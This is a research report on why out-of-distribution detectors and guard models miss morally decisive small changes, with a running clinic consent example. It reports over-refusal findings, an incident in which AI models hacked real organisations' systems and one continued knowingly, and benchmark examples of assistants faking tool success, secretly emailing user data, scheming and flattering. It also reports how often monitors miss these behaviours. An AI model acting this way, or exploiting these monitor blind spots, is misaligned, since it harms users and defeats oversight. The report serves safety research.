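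The study covered 40 detection methods. On the real skin photographs, methods based on the network's internal features had an average AUROC 7.1 percentage points lower for dissimilar marks than for similar ones, while the drop for confidence-based methods was only 1.5 points. The researchers attribute the larger drop to the way many feature-based methods treat variance. In the skin networks, changing a mark's colour tended to shift the features in directions that already varied widely among familiar images. Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to those directions, so even a large change of colour may add little to the score.

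In the clinic calculation, suppose the consent feature has a standard deviation of 3 among ordinary requests instead of 1, perhaps because the feature also responds to other wording about permission. The same 3-unit shift then adds only 3²/9 = 1 to the average score, and the detector flags Variant B about 6% of the time instead of 16%.

Anthony and colleagues reduced the difference between colours by removing the five directions most sensitive to colour before computing the distance. They found these directions using colour charts, and removing them also helped with ink. Li and colleagues' directions did not transfer between collections. Anthony and colleagues' directions probably worked for both charts and ink because both differ from skin lesions in colour. Both groups needed examples of unfamiliar images to choose the directions.

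The effect isn't universal. At some layers, red ink was no easier to detect than purple or black. A method that reconstructs each image with a generative model and measures the error performed no worse on dissimilar colours in any of the skin tests. The marks that detectors missed weren't necessarily harmless, since the networks' accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points on photographs with purple ink and 9 points on those with black ink.

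No one has tested for this effect in text. If it occurs there, the clinic's detector might respond more strongly to an unusual type of record than to a withdrawal of consent, because the type of record varied across the validated requests, while the patient had always consented.

### Are these faults in detection itself?

One objection to this diagnosis is that it only shows faults in particular sets of features, so the same detectors should work on a network with better features. Li and colleagues partly agree. They write that OOD detection is not "fundamentally difficult", since a dog is clearly distinguishable from a car or a truck, but that training only on vehicles doesn't require a network to learn the distinction.

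There is good evidence that a model's features affect detection. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 that had the same architecture but different training. Detection performance varied between versions, and a version's accuracy on familiar images did not reliably predict it. Fort and colleagues' results with a pretrained vision transformer also support the claim that features matter.

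But features that help detect one kind of novelty can be poor for detecting another. Yang, Kar and colleagues compared DINOv2 before and after further training on narrow collections such as satellite images, playing cards and photographs of food. They tested it on images from entirely different collections and on images from the same collection whose classes were left out of training. The table gives the average miss rate for the nearest-neighbour detector.

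| Features | Images from other collections | New classes in the same collection |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 before further training | 0.9% | 79.7% |
| DINOv2 after further training | 25.4% | 61.9% |

With the general features, the detector was excellent at flagging images from other collections, but it missed most of the new classes that looked like the training data. Further training helped it flag those classes, though it still missed more than half of them, and made it worse at flagging images from other collections. Variant B is more like a new class in the same collection, which the detector didn't flag well with either set of features.

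The clinic calculation suggests one reason why general features are not enough. A network that retains more information about each request is less likely to lose the consent clause, but it will also retain more about names, dates, phrasing and layout. Those details also affect the distance score, so the detection rate may fall, as it did when the number of features rose from 100 to 1,000.

Li and colleagues conclude that a detector needs a simplified representation of each input, one that keeps the differences that matter and ideally nothing else. They give the example of a collection with 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds. If it contains equal numbers of dogs and cats, and every breed within a species is equally common, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A model that tracks breeds would then treat every dog as far more unusual than any cat. Someone who wants to detect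 other animals should ignore breeds, but someone looking for rare breeds needs them, so the data alone can't determine which differences matter.

The reply is therefore correct that a detector could in principle catch Variant B. But the developers would have to decide in advance that consent mattered, just as they would to create the finer labels that would make Variant B a semantic shift.

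## Why can two situations that look alike differ morally, and do language models notice?

Consent is one of many facts that can decide what ought to be done, and moral philosophers disagree about whether anyone could list them all. The clinic might not need a list if its AI assistant could identify the decisive facts without one, and researchers have tested language models for this ability. Their experiments are direct evidence about the models' moral judgments, but none tested an OOD detector, so any conclusion about detectors is an inference.

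### How one fact can reverse a verdict

Two situations that look alike can differ morally because of facts that may leave no visible trace but that a description can state in a few words. Driving a neighbour's car to the shops is fine if she has agreed and wrong if she hasn't, although the car, keys and route are the same. Selling your bicycle is fine unless you have promised it to somebody else. A bump in a corridor is an accident or an assault depending on what the person meant. Skipping lunch is your own business if the lunch is yours, but not if it is for a child in your care.

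Almost all moral philosophers accept supervenience, the principle that two situations can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other respect. But that other difference may not appear in the input a detector receives, and the principle doesn't require it to be large. A routine request to the clinic and Variant B, the same request plus a withdrawal of consent, may have nearly the same features but call for different actions. Anyone who treats a low novelty score as a sign that the usual action is safe assumes that such cases won't come up in practice.

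The same fact can also count differently in different contexts. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy calls this the holism of reasons and defends it in *Moral Reasons* (1993) and *Ethics Without Principles* (2004). In one of his examples, someone borrows a book from a friend, which is normally a reason to return it to the friend, but then learns that the friend stole it from a library. Dancy thinks that having borrowed the book from the friend is then no longer any reason to return it to him, rather than a reason outweighed by the library's stronger claim.

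Dancy also separates facts that are reasons from facts that allow other facts to be reasons. A promise is a reason to do what one promised, but not if it was made under threat. The absence of threats allows the promise to be a reason without being a second reason itself. Similarly, a patient's signature on a consent form is a reason to send her records to her relative if she signed freely, but not if the relative forced her to sign. In that case, the clinic's staff might even treat the signature as a warning.

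Holism makes it harder to fix the clinic's detector by adding a consent feature. A feature that records only whether a form is on file has the same value for a patient who signed freely and one who was forced to, so the detector would also need information about how the patient came to sign.

### Could a finite set of principles cover the cases?

Dancy concludes that moral judgment doesn't depend on general principles, a view known as particularism. Generalists think it does. W. D. Ross, for example, argued in *The Right and the Good* (1930) that a few basic duties, such as keeping promises and not harming others, always count for something, even when another duty outweighs them. A follower of Ross could say that Dancy misdescribes the duty in his example. If the basic duty is to return things to their rightful owner, it was owed to the library from the start.

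In *Principled Ethics* (2006), Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge accept holism but deny that it rules out principles, because a principle can state when a fact counts as a reason. The clinic could adopt the rule that consent is a reason to send the records unless the patient was forced, didn't understand the form or has since changed her mind. Under this one-sentence rule, consent counts in some contexts and not in others, as holism requires. Dancy replies that nothing guarantees that the list of exceptions ends, so a finite rule would get every case right only by coincidence.

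In an essay published in 2000, Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith pointed out that people learn words such as "right" and "wrong" from a limited number of examples, then apply them to new cases in ways that others can follow. They argued that this would be hard to explain if right actions shared no pattern. Particularists can reply that a person may learn a pattern without being able to state it, as people do with faces. A neural network might also learn an unstated pattern, but only if its examples reveal it, and the clinic's validation requests did not.

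The dispute matters less to the clinic than it might seem, because even if Ross was right about the basic duties, someone still has to work out which details of a request bear on them. The developers overlooked one such detail, withdrawal.

### Finding the facts that matter

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar call the ability to pick out the important facts of a case moral sensitivity. They surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested the ethical competence of language models. Only 23 evaluated this ability, some of them indirectly. Nearly all gave the models short cases with most of the irrelevant material already removed, and they counted only one that made a model find the relevant facts in a raw stream of information.

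A short case makes the task easier because readers assume that whatever it mentions is important. In a real request to the clinic, the withdrawal of consent might appear among greetings, dates, reference numbers and earlier messages. A model that answers correctly about consent in a two-sentence exercise might still miss the withdrawal in a request like that.

For several years, researchers have been writing cases that differ in one important fact. In 2021, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues released ETHICS, a large set of everyday moral scenarios. Some of its tasks group closely related examples, such as one duty with several possible excuses. In the same style, a person who had agreed to walk a dog might have a good excuse if the dog is at the vet, but not if the dog is brown. A model got credit only if it judged every example in a group correctly, so it could not succeed by reacting to the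 topic alone.

MoralExceptQA, which Jin, Levine and colleagues published in 2022, is a set of cases about when people may break a familiar rule. Jumping a queue is normally wrong, but many people would allow it for somebody who needs only a moment's help. ClarifyDelphi, which Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a model that generates questions about a situation before anyone judges it. Its training rewarded questions whose possible answers would lead to very different verdicts. Lying to a friend is usually wrong, but it may be right if the lie saves the friend's life, so the model should generate a question about why the person lied. For the clinic, a good question would be whether the patient's consent still stands, but a standard OOD detector can't generate that question.

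These projects showed that people can write such cases in large numbers. The models they tested are long out of date, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems.

### Small edits that should change the verdict

Changing a few words in the description of an action can change people's moral judgment of it while leaving a language model's almost the same. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) took 30 short descriptions of actions from earlier psychological studies and changed a few words in each, sometimes only a single letter. People and several language models then rated both versions. The table shows some of the average ratings from people and from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Negative ratings mean morally bad and positive ratings mean morally good.

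| Original action | Edit | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | "shame" becomes "shave" | −2.94 to 0.48 | −3.90 to −3.82 |
| Closing a lift door on an elderly neighbour | "neighbor" becomes "mosquito" | −2.36 to 1.22 | −3.47 to −3.28 |
| Paying debts before buying things for oneself | The purchases become food for one's children | 2.56 to −0.32 | 3.70 to 3.81 |
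| Copying a classmate's exam answers | The answers become notes about the exam | −2.24 to −1.27 | −3.80 to −2.37 |
| Breaking a wounded fighter's hand to get information | "broke" becomes "took" | −2.30 to −1.16 | −3.94 to −2.59 |

In the first three rows, the edit hardly changed GPT-4o-mini's rating. In the last two, its rating changed more than people's did, so it can respond to small edits. People also disagreed widely about the edited versions, some of which are very odd, so their average ratings are not a precise standard. GPT-4o-mini is also far weaker than the best models of 2026.

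The results still show why agreement on familiar cases can mislead. Earlier research found a correlation of 0.95 between people's ratings and those of GPT-3.5, an older model, on 464 moral scenarios, some of which Schröder and colleagues later edited. Schröder and colleagues argue that a language model generalises to texts with similar words, which may not have similar meanings. If so, the assistant could make the same mistake as a detector that scores Variant B as familiar, and both of the clinic's safeguards would fail on the same request.

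Language models have made similar errors in medical cases. In a study led by Mount Sinai and the Rabin Medical Center, researchers altered well-known medical ethics problems. The models sometimes missed the change and usually defaulted to the well-known answer, according to MLO's *Potential medical ethics errors in AI* (2025).

### What a model represents about a moral case

A model may register a morally important word internally even if its answer doesn't depend on that word. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) examines 14 freely available models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It uses minimal pairs, which are two descriptions that differ in a few words and call for different judgments. In one pair, somebody either comforts or mocks a crying child at a playground.

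The two versions in each pair differed in one to three tokens. Five annotators, who didn't know what the researchers expected, rated 242 pairs. The researchers kept the 227 on which the annotators largely agreed. Of these, 80 were moral, 107 concerned other standards such as manners or prudence, and 40 described good and bad things without judging anybody's conduct.

The models generally distinguished the two versions, preferring the better one by at least a small margin in 57 to 80 of the 80 moral pairs, depending on the model and the surrounding text. But Variant B is probably harder, because a clause withdrawing consent only states a fact, while a word such as "mocking" already expresses disapproval.

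The models also represented which standard was at stake. The researchers showed each model five example sentences, then asked it to complete a phrase naming the standard that applied to the action. Every model favoured the annotators' choice in 81 to 92% of cases. The researchers could also read the standard from the models' hidden states, the internal numbers that a model computes for each token. A monitor could therefore use those numbers to detect that a request raises a moral question. However, knowing the standard wouldn't separate the two versions of a minimal pair, because both fall under the same one. The clinic's routine requests, for example, raise a question of consent just as Variant B does.

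Liga and colleagues also looked for parts of the models that respond specifically to moral content. They used sparse autoencoders, which re-express a hidden state as a sum of a few components from a large learned set. In every autoencoder, some components responded more to moral prompts than to neutral ones, but most of these were responding to the word "morally". In one small model, 91 such components had an average activation of 0.150 on moral prompts ending in "morally". Replacing that word with "typically" reduced the average to 0.007. Adding "morally" to the end of neutral prompts raised it from 0.001 to 0.096. An alarm based on these components would respond to moral vocabulary, which Variant B doesn't need to contain.

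The autoencoders described individual prompts fairly well, but they explained a median of only 4% of the difference between the two versions of a pair. Some recent OOD detectors use sparse autoencoders. If those autoencoders have the same weakness, the detectors might give a routine request and Variant B nearly identical scores, although nobody has tested this.

The study also found no separate mechanism for moral verdicts. In each model, the researchers identified ten attention heads (parts that carry information between tokens) whose output strongly affected moral answers. The same heads contributed just as much to judgments about manners, prudence, beauty and evidence. Removing their output weakened the models' preference for the better version by a fifth to a quarter, for moral and other standards alike. A developer who monitored these heads for moral trouble would therefore also see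 activity caused by bad manners or ugliness.

### Edits that should leave the verdict alone

A model can also respond to details that shouldn't matter. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They had a language model rewrite the posts without changing the underlying conflict. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and agreed that all of them preserved the conflict. Four other models then decided who was at fault in each version.

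Surface edits, such as changing the weather or adding an irrelevant sentence, changed 7.5% of verdicts. This is roughly the rate expected from chance, because the models' verdicts differed in 4 to 13% of cases when they judged the same post repeatedly. Shifts in viewpoint, such as retelling the story in the third person, changed 24.3% of verdicts. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same after surface edits but changed after a shift in viewpoint.

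The way the researchers asked for a verdict mattered even more. They tried asking for the explanation first, moving the instructions within the prompt, and giving no instructions. Only 35.7% of the verdicts they compared stayed the same across all three arrangements. An organisation that tests a model with one prompt and deploys it with another may therefore get different judgments even on the cases it tested.

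Some of this instability may not be a mistake. Many of the posts are hard to judge, and verdicts changed most often where a model was already inconsistent. A first-person account may also reveal something about its narrator that a neutral retelling leaves out. Variant B has neither complication, because the clinic is not allowed to send the records after consent has ended, no matter who tells the story.

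Tests like this one can't show by themselves that a model responds to the facts that matter. An assistant that approved every request would give the same answer to Variant A, the harmless request in an unfamiliar language, as to a routine one, so it would appear stable. But it would also send the records in Variant B. Researchers therefore need to test both edits that should change the assistant's answer and edits that shouldn't.

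Irrelevant detail has been a problem for some models, but recent results are better. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) asked six models and members of the public to analyse moral cases, then had other people choose the better of two analyses. On 12 published cases, no model did significantly worse than the public on any of five skills. On 12 new cases with less morally loaded language and more irrelevant detail, three models did significantly worse at identifying the important facts.

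The differences were modest. On the researchers' statistical scale, the weakest model would win about 41% of comparisons with the public's answers, and the least affected of the three would win about 47%. The researchers had also made the comparison harder for the models by choosing the best of several human answers for each case. Professional philosophers did no better than the public. The new cases were both unfamiliar and noisier, so the study can't show which change hurt the models.

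Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion in a larger study, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. They generated 1,000 moral cases and asked eight newer models to list the morally relevant facts in each. They then added irrelevant details, short unrelated stories or old chat conversations. The models often listed a different number of facts afterwards, but the content of the lists stayed similar. The average cosine similarity between the lists' embeddings, where 1 means they point in the same direction, was between 0.80 and 0.86 for each model, compared with 0.61 for lists from unrelated cases.

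This similarity measure may share a weakness with OOD detectors. It converts each text to a set of numbers and compares those, so it could miss a small change with a large moral effect. For example, it might rate the lists "the patient has consented" and "the patient has withdrawn consent" as similar. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that their measure could be too coarse to register some moral differences, and that a model giving the same generic answer every time would appear perfectly stable. They never changed a morally relevant fact, so the study doesn't test a case like Variant B.

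Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, discusses both studies, which he helped to write. He thinks current models can disregard irrelevant details in written cases, though he allows that the newer test may not be demanding enough. He also describes an experiment in which the important fact itself changed by degrees. His group wrote 100 sequences of seven statements, with each statement making an option more worth choosing than the one before, and compared every statement with 30 unrelated alternatives. A coherent model should choose the option more often as the option improves. The best models scored between 70% and 80% for coherence, compared with 10% for a model without the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

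The models seemed less coherent on statements further from those this later training covered, though Lazar offers this as a hypothesis to test. If he is right, a model's moral judgment is least dependable on subjects far from its training, and an OOD detector might flag those subjects. The detector would still have trouble with Variant B, which is on a familiar subject.

### Noticing a fact and acting on it

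A model may mention the decisive fact and still take the wrong action. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison (2026) asked 18 versions of language models for help getting around rules that didn't deserve obedience because they were unjust or absurd, came from an illegitimate authority, or allowed a justified exception. The models refused 75.4% of the requests, even when helping posed no separate safety risk. In 57.5% of cases, they engaged with the reason the rule shouldn't apply, but they often still didn't help.

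The size of the problem varies between developers. According to Lazar, OpenAI's models refused justified and unjustified requests at nearly the same rate, while xAI's Grok was willing to help with many of both. Claude and Gemini distinguished between them better. The clinic faces the opposite danger, an assistant that complies when it should refuse. But if a model can recognize that a request is justified and still refuse it, the clinic's assistant might acknowledge that consent was withdrawn and still send the records.

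Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a case in which the morality of an attack depended on whether its target was real. Anthropic had asked its models to break into fictional organisations as a security exercise. The instructions described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected, and in three incidents they gained access to real organisations' systems. Attacking an invented company harms nobody, but attacking a real one that never agreed to take part is wrong. The two can look alike to a model because such exercises often include realistic details. One of the three models involved recognised that its target was real and continued. Another correctly suspected that it was on the open internet, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. The third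 stopped once it found evidence that its target was real. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, and cautions that this was not a controlled comparison. The incidents also did not test any OOD detector, so they are not direct evidence about what such detectors miss.

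## What happened when detectors were tested on unforeseen misconduct by AI assistants?

In May 2026, Feng and colleagues published what they believe is the first benchmark for detecting many kinds of AI assistant misconduct that monitors never saw in training. Adding OOD detectors to a guard model raised the detection rate by several percentage points, but hardly helped with deceptive tool use or insecure code. These results are direct evidence about assistants' conversations, but applying them to the clinic is still an inference because the researchers did not compare situations that differ in one morally decisive fact.

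### Training on some misconduct and testing on the rest

Feng and colleagues deliberately made the training set for their monitors narrow. They took prompts from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations from Anthropic, and had a language model write replies with varying degrees of harmful intent. A second model scored the harm, and the researchers used the scores to divide the 85,164 conversations into safe and unsafe.

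The Misalignment Out Of Distribution benchmark tests monitors on seven other kinds of misconduct. In the first four, the prompts also differ from those in the training data. The last three combine the usual prompts with unusual replies.

- **Jailbreaks:** The user disguises a harmful request, for example in a simple cipher, and the assistant complies.
- **Missing tools:** The assistant pretends that a function exists when it doesn't, or that a failed one worked. In one conversation it tries to create a music playlist, gets an error message, and tells the user that the playlist is ready.
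- **Hidden tool use:** The assistant takes an action that the user doesn't know about. Asked whether 17 is a prime number, it first sends an email with the user's profile data attached.
- **Insecure code:** The assistant writes code with a security flaw and doesn't mention it.
- **Scheming:** The assistant's written reasoning reveals a plan to harm the user without being noticed.
- **Extreme sycophancy:** The assistant flatters the user instead of telling the truth.
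- **Controlling:** The assistant subtly steers the user towards harmful behaviour.

To check that these kinds of misconduct were new, the researchers had a language model search samples of the training data for them. It found most kinds in less than 1% of conversations, but it found jailbreaks in 2.9% and controlling replies in 7.8%. The researchers attribute most of these matches to mistakes by the checking model. The test conversations overlapped with the training data in length and reading difficulty, so a monitor couldn't succeed just by flagging long or complicated texts.

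To combine a guard model with a detector, the researchers added their scores:

*s(x)* = *g(x)* + *λ* · *d(x)*

Here *g* is the guard's score, *d* is the detector's score and *λ* is the detector's weight. With the false positive rate fixed at 1%, they chose the largest *λ* that did not reduce the share of familiar misconduct caught. None of the seven unforeseen kinds of misconduct influenced the threshold or *λ*.

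One detector measured Mahalanobis distance, using the guard model's features. The other measured perplexity, using a language model that the researchers had trained further on safe conversations. The table shows recall, the share of each kind of misconduct that the monitors caught, when the underlying model was Gemma 2 9B, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google.

| Misconduct | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
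|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
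| Average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The average includes familiar misconduct, about nine-tenths of which the guard caught on its own. On the seven unforeseen kinds alone, the guard's recall was 31.3%. Adding Mahalanobis distance raised it to 38.1%, and using both detectors raised it to 39.2%. This improvement is similar to the one in the average, but the best monitor still missed about six in ten conversations with unforeseen misconduct.

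The results are close to useless for missing tools, hidden tool use and insecure code. Flagging one conversation in a hundred at random would catch 1% of each. Mahalanobis distance did better, but its recall never exceeded 3.6% for missing tools, 8.5% for hidden tool use or 3.2% for insecure code on any of the six models the researchers tried.

Two other approaches missed most misconduct. An ensemble of five guard models caught 37.1% of misconduct on average, slightly less than a single guard, because the five nearly always agreed. A language model asked to rate each conversation against written principles caught 14.7% of hidden tool use, more than any detector, but only 18.2% of misconduct on average. It sometimes gave harmless conversations very bad ratings, so the threshold had to be strict to keep false alarms at 1%.

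### Why the detectors missed so much

Feng and colleagues examined the perplexity of individual words to see why average perplexity helped detect some kinds of misconduct but not others. Much of the flattery in a sycophantic reply was hard to predict, which raised the average, but a conversation about a missing tool had only a few surprising words, and they barely affected it.

Suppose a false claim of success adds 5 to the negative log probability of each of 8 tokens in a 400-token conversation. The average rises by 40/400 = 0.1, which raises perplexity by about 11%. If flattery instead adds 1 to each of 200 tokens, the average rises by 0.5 and perplexity by about 65%. Ordinary conversations probably vary enough in perplexity to hide the first increase. A withdrawal of consent in a long request to the clinic would be hard to detect for the same reason.

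Adding perplexity reduced recall on hidden tool use from 2.8% to 0.1%, which averaging doesn't explain. One possible reason is that function calls repeat the same names and formats, which makes them easy to predict. The resulting low perplexity would lower the combined score of a conversation that the guard alone would have flagged.

To explain the results for Mahalanobis distance, the researchers plotted the features of a larger guard model, Qwen2.5-32B, along the directions in which they varied most. Familiar conversations lay mainly along a line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling conversations lay along the same line, so their features weren't especially unusual. Conversations about tools and code lay further from it, and the detector brought the largest relative improvements on those conversations.

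But relative improvements can mislead when the baseline is near zero. With this model, recall on insecure code rose from 0% to 3.2%, an infinite relative improvement. Recall on jailbreaks rose from 32.0% to 54.2%, a smaller relative improvement but a larger absolute one.

Many of the test conversations looked similar to the training data in the plot, although the earlier check had found that they were new. The researchers believe that a model's features can merge cases whose differences didn't matter in training, just as the small image network merged dogs with cats. They did not test this explanation separately, but it would fit a guard model whose training had never required it to distinguish successful function calls from failed ones. Even so, the guard's features were more useful than those of the same model before guard training. With those earlier features, Mahalanobis distance raised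 average recall only to 39.4%.

How the scores are combined may also matter. Suppose *λ* is 0.1 and the threshold is 6. If the guard gives a conversation a score of 0, any distance above 60 triggers an alarm. If the guard is confident the conversation is safe and scores it −4, the distance must exceed 100. A detector therefore helps most when the guard is unsure. In the clinic, a guard whose only examples of record transfers were legitimate might be very confident about Variant B, the usual request plus a withdrawal of consent. Feng and colleagues report both detectors only in combination with a guard, so their results don't show how much the guard's confidence reduced the detectors' effect.

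### False alarms and larger models

The guard combined with Mahalanobis distance missed most deceptive tool use but falsely flagged 98.4% of 500 harmless, machine-translated Swahili conversations. On the same Swahili conversations, the guard alone flagged none, and the guard combined with perplexity flagged 10.9%. A large enough Mahalanobis distance can therefore outweigh a guard score that indicates no harm, but the tool conversations rarely had a distance that large.

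These false alarms could cancel the detector's advantage. If one harmless conversation in a hundred were as unusual as the Swahili ones, the overall false positive rate would rise from 1% to about 2%. At 2%, the guard alone catches 44.1% of misconduct on average, almost as much as the 44.8% it catches with Mahalanobis distance in the main experiment.

The researchers answer that developers can easily remove such false alarms once they have checked that the conversations are harmless. When they added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the Mahalanobis detector, the false positive rate on Swahili fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, and average recall on misconduct stayed at 44.8%. This is a strong practical argument because the correction needed so few examples. However, each correction fixes only one kind of false alarm, and someone has to notice that kind first.

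Their other main argument is that adding a detector can help more than using a much larger guard model. With both detectors, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters caught 36.7% of misconduct on average. A 32-billion-parameter guard model from the same family caught 36.0% without detectors. The smaller model did better on jailbreaks and scheming but worse on controlling replies, where it caught 74.2% and the larger model caught 86.3%. The smaller model caught no hidden tool use or insecure code.

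The Gemma models did not show the same advantage. With both detectors, the smallest caught 34.8%, less than the 38.8% and 40.4% that the two larger guards caught alone. But adding Mahalanobis distance to a guard improved the average for each of the six models by 2.6 to 7.6 percentage points, so the case for adding a detector doesn't depend on smaller guards beating larger ones.

More varied training also improved detection of some kinds of misconduct. When the researchers trained the Gemma 2 9B guard on hidden tool use as well, its recall on missing tools rose from 0.6% to 28.4%. Training on all six other kinds raised recall on scheming from 37.1% to 81.6%, but recall on insecure code reached only 1.9%.

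*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) reports higher figures for detectors that learn only from safe examples. It tested them on six language models and three categories of unsafe behaviour. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC between 75.6% and 91.4%, depending on the model. A simple classifier trained on labelled unsafe examples reached 97.2% to 99.3%.

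Chen and colleagues also introduced a detector that groups similar safe inputs and compares each new input with the nearest group, using only a small subset of the components that a sparse autoencoder finds. On Llama 3 8B, its AUROC was 93.7%, compared with 91.3% for Mahalanobis distance and 97.2% for the classifier. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, the three methods would catch about 44%, 34% and 65% of unsafe inputs, respectively, at a 1% false positive rate. The higher AUROC figures are therefore compatible with the modest recall in the benchmark.

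### Misconduct that looks familiar

The benchmark results don't consistently follow the pattern found in tests on images, which suggest that detectors do worst when new inputs resemble the training data. Controlling replies answered the usual kind of prompt and were often subtle, yet the guard alone caught 82.7% of them. Insecure code, which Feng and colleagues describe as highly out-of-distribution, was among the hardest to catch.

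The guard's results probably depended on how closely a conversation resembled the misconduct in its training data. A controlling reply looks new compared with safe conversations, but it has much in common with the harmful advice the guard was trained on, which helped the guard detect it. Insecure code resembled neither harmful advice nor ordinary chat, so the guard's training gave it no basis for flagging the code as unsafe. An experiment to settle this would have to vary similarity to safe examples and similarity to unsafe examples separately.

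The failed playlist nevertheless resembles Variant B, where a single clause makes the usual action wrong. The assistant's final message would have been correct if the function had worked, but a single error message makes it a lie. Monitors caught very few conversations like this one, which supports the worry about the clinic, but the comparison is an inference.

It is also unclear what triggered the few successful alarms. The benchmark has no matching conversations in which an assistant uses the same tools honestly or writes secure code for the same tasks. If the detector flagged a conversation because of its unfamiliar function definitions, it would also have flagged an honest report that the playlist had failed. Recall on the dishonest version alone doesn't show whether the detector responded to the deception or to the format.

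### Tests on closely matched texts

In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) compared texts that are much more alike. They built a detector from about 40,000 harmless prompts. It uses three models to turn text into numbers, then measures each new prompt's position relative to the nearest harmless ones. One version had an AUROC of 96.3% to 99.4% on six collections of toxic or hateful text, and 58.0% to 95.8% on six collections of harmful requests and attacks.

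The first set of results may partly reflect differences in style, because the harmless prompts were mostly instructions to an assistant, while several of the collections of hateful text consist of tweets. The detector also did well in more than 14 languages, but the researchers seem to have compared harmful text in each language with harmless text in English. If so, the result doesn't show whether the detector would wrongly flag harmless text in Swahili, for example.

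Ganguly and colleagues then tried a much harder comparison, using pairs of replies from HH-RLHF in which people had preferred one reply and rejected the other. The two replies sometimes differed by a single word. Their detector, the older detectors and existing safety models all had an AUROC of about 50%. This is the closest published result to a test on minimal pairs, but the preferred replies also contained a lot of toxic text. The researchers blame the data for the failure, which is plausible because a detector can hardly learn what is safe from unsafe examples.

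They also report a contrary result for an attack called HILL, which rewrites harmful requests as innocent-looking questions from a student. Their detector separated these from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 98%, so a detector can catch some harmful requests deliberately disguised as ordinary ones. A comparison with harmless questions in the same student style would show whether the detector responded to the harm or to the disguise.

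A detector may respond to a cue that accompanies the misconduct rather than to the misconduct itself. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in a prompt and to use a faulty rule when "Bob" did. They fitted detectors to easy Alice prompts and tested whether the detectors flagged Bob prompts. When they replaced the two names with two groups of names and tested on names the detectors hadn't seen, the Mahalanobis distance detector did no better than before on any task except modular addition, and often did much worse. It had probably been responding to Alice's name rather than to the faulty reasoning.

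The alarms also did not consistently coincide with wrong answers. One of the better detectors for Llama 3.1 had an AUROC of 80.6% on questions where the correct method and the faulty rule gave the same answer, and 76.6% where they gave different answers. For Mistral 7B, the figures were 92.6% and 96.4%. This detector had access to unlabelled test prompts, which the clinic's detector wouldn't have. Johnston and colleagues found no detector that worked across all their models and tasks.

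*Agent Safety From Within* (2026) uses better controls, pairing each unsafe tool-use episode with a safe one that is as similar as possible. In one experiment, a score from the internal states of a small Qwen model ranked the unsafe and harmless versions correctly 98.1% of the time. When the harmless version was compared with a placebo, which had been changed without becoming unsafe, the figure was only 54.4%. The internal states therefore responded to the unsafe change, not just to any edit. But recognising unsafe tool use is a different task from recognising novelty, so the result doesn't show that a standard detector would raise an alarm.

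Suitable moral pairs also exist. Liga and colleagues used one that contrasts lying to save innocent lives with lying to save one's public face, but they studied how models process such pairs and did not test OOD detectors on them. Two searches of the preprint server arXiv found no test of a standard detector on validated moral minimal pairs, though one may have appeared elsewhere. Such a test would compare the detector's scores for the two versions in a pair and for a third version, with an equally small change that leaves the right action the same. In the clinic example, this change could be an added clause about the patient's new phone number.

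## Which remedies help with familiar-looking cases, and what does each require?

General repairs to OOD detection help a detector catch more new inputs. But to catch Variant B, the clinic's usual request with a withdrawal of consent, a person or system probably has to single out consent first. The evidence on general repairs is direct but comes mostly from images. Applying it to the clinic is an inference, and so is most of what follows about repairs aimed at one moral fact.

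### Larger models and more data

Larger networks trained on more data detect new objects better, as Fort and colleagues found with a pretrained vision transformer. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* tests the extent of this improvement on ImageNet-OOD, which shows new objects in the usual style. The softmax score missed 83.2% of the images when computed with ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, and still missed 56.2% with the largest version of DINOv2.

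Even the largest model's features did not fully separate new objects from familiar ones. The oracle, which learns from labelled examples of both, fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC, and the best ordinary detector did worse.

Some of the benefit of scale may come from earlier training on the test objects. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks and found that detection generally improved with accuracy on ordinary images. Among the more accurate networks, those pretrained on ImageNet-21K did much better than their accuracy alone would predict. The images in ImageNet-OOD come from ImageNet-21K, so these networks had probably already trained on the objects the test treats as new.

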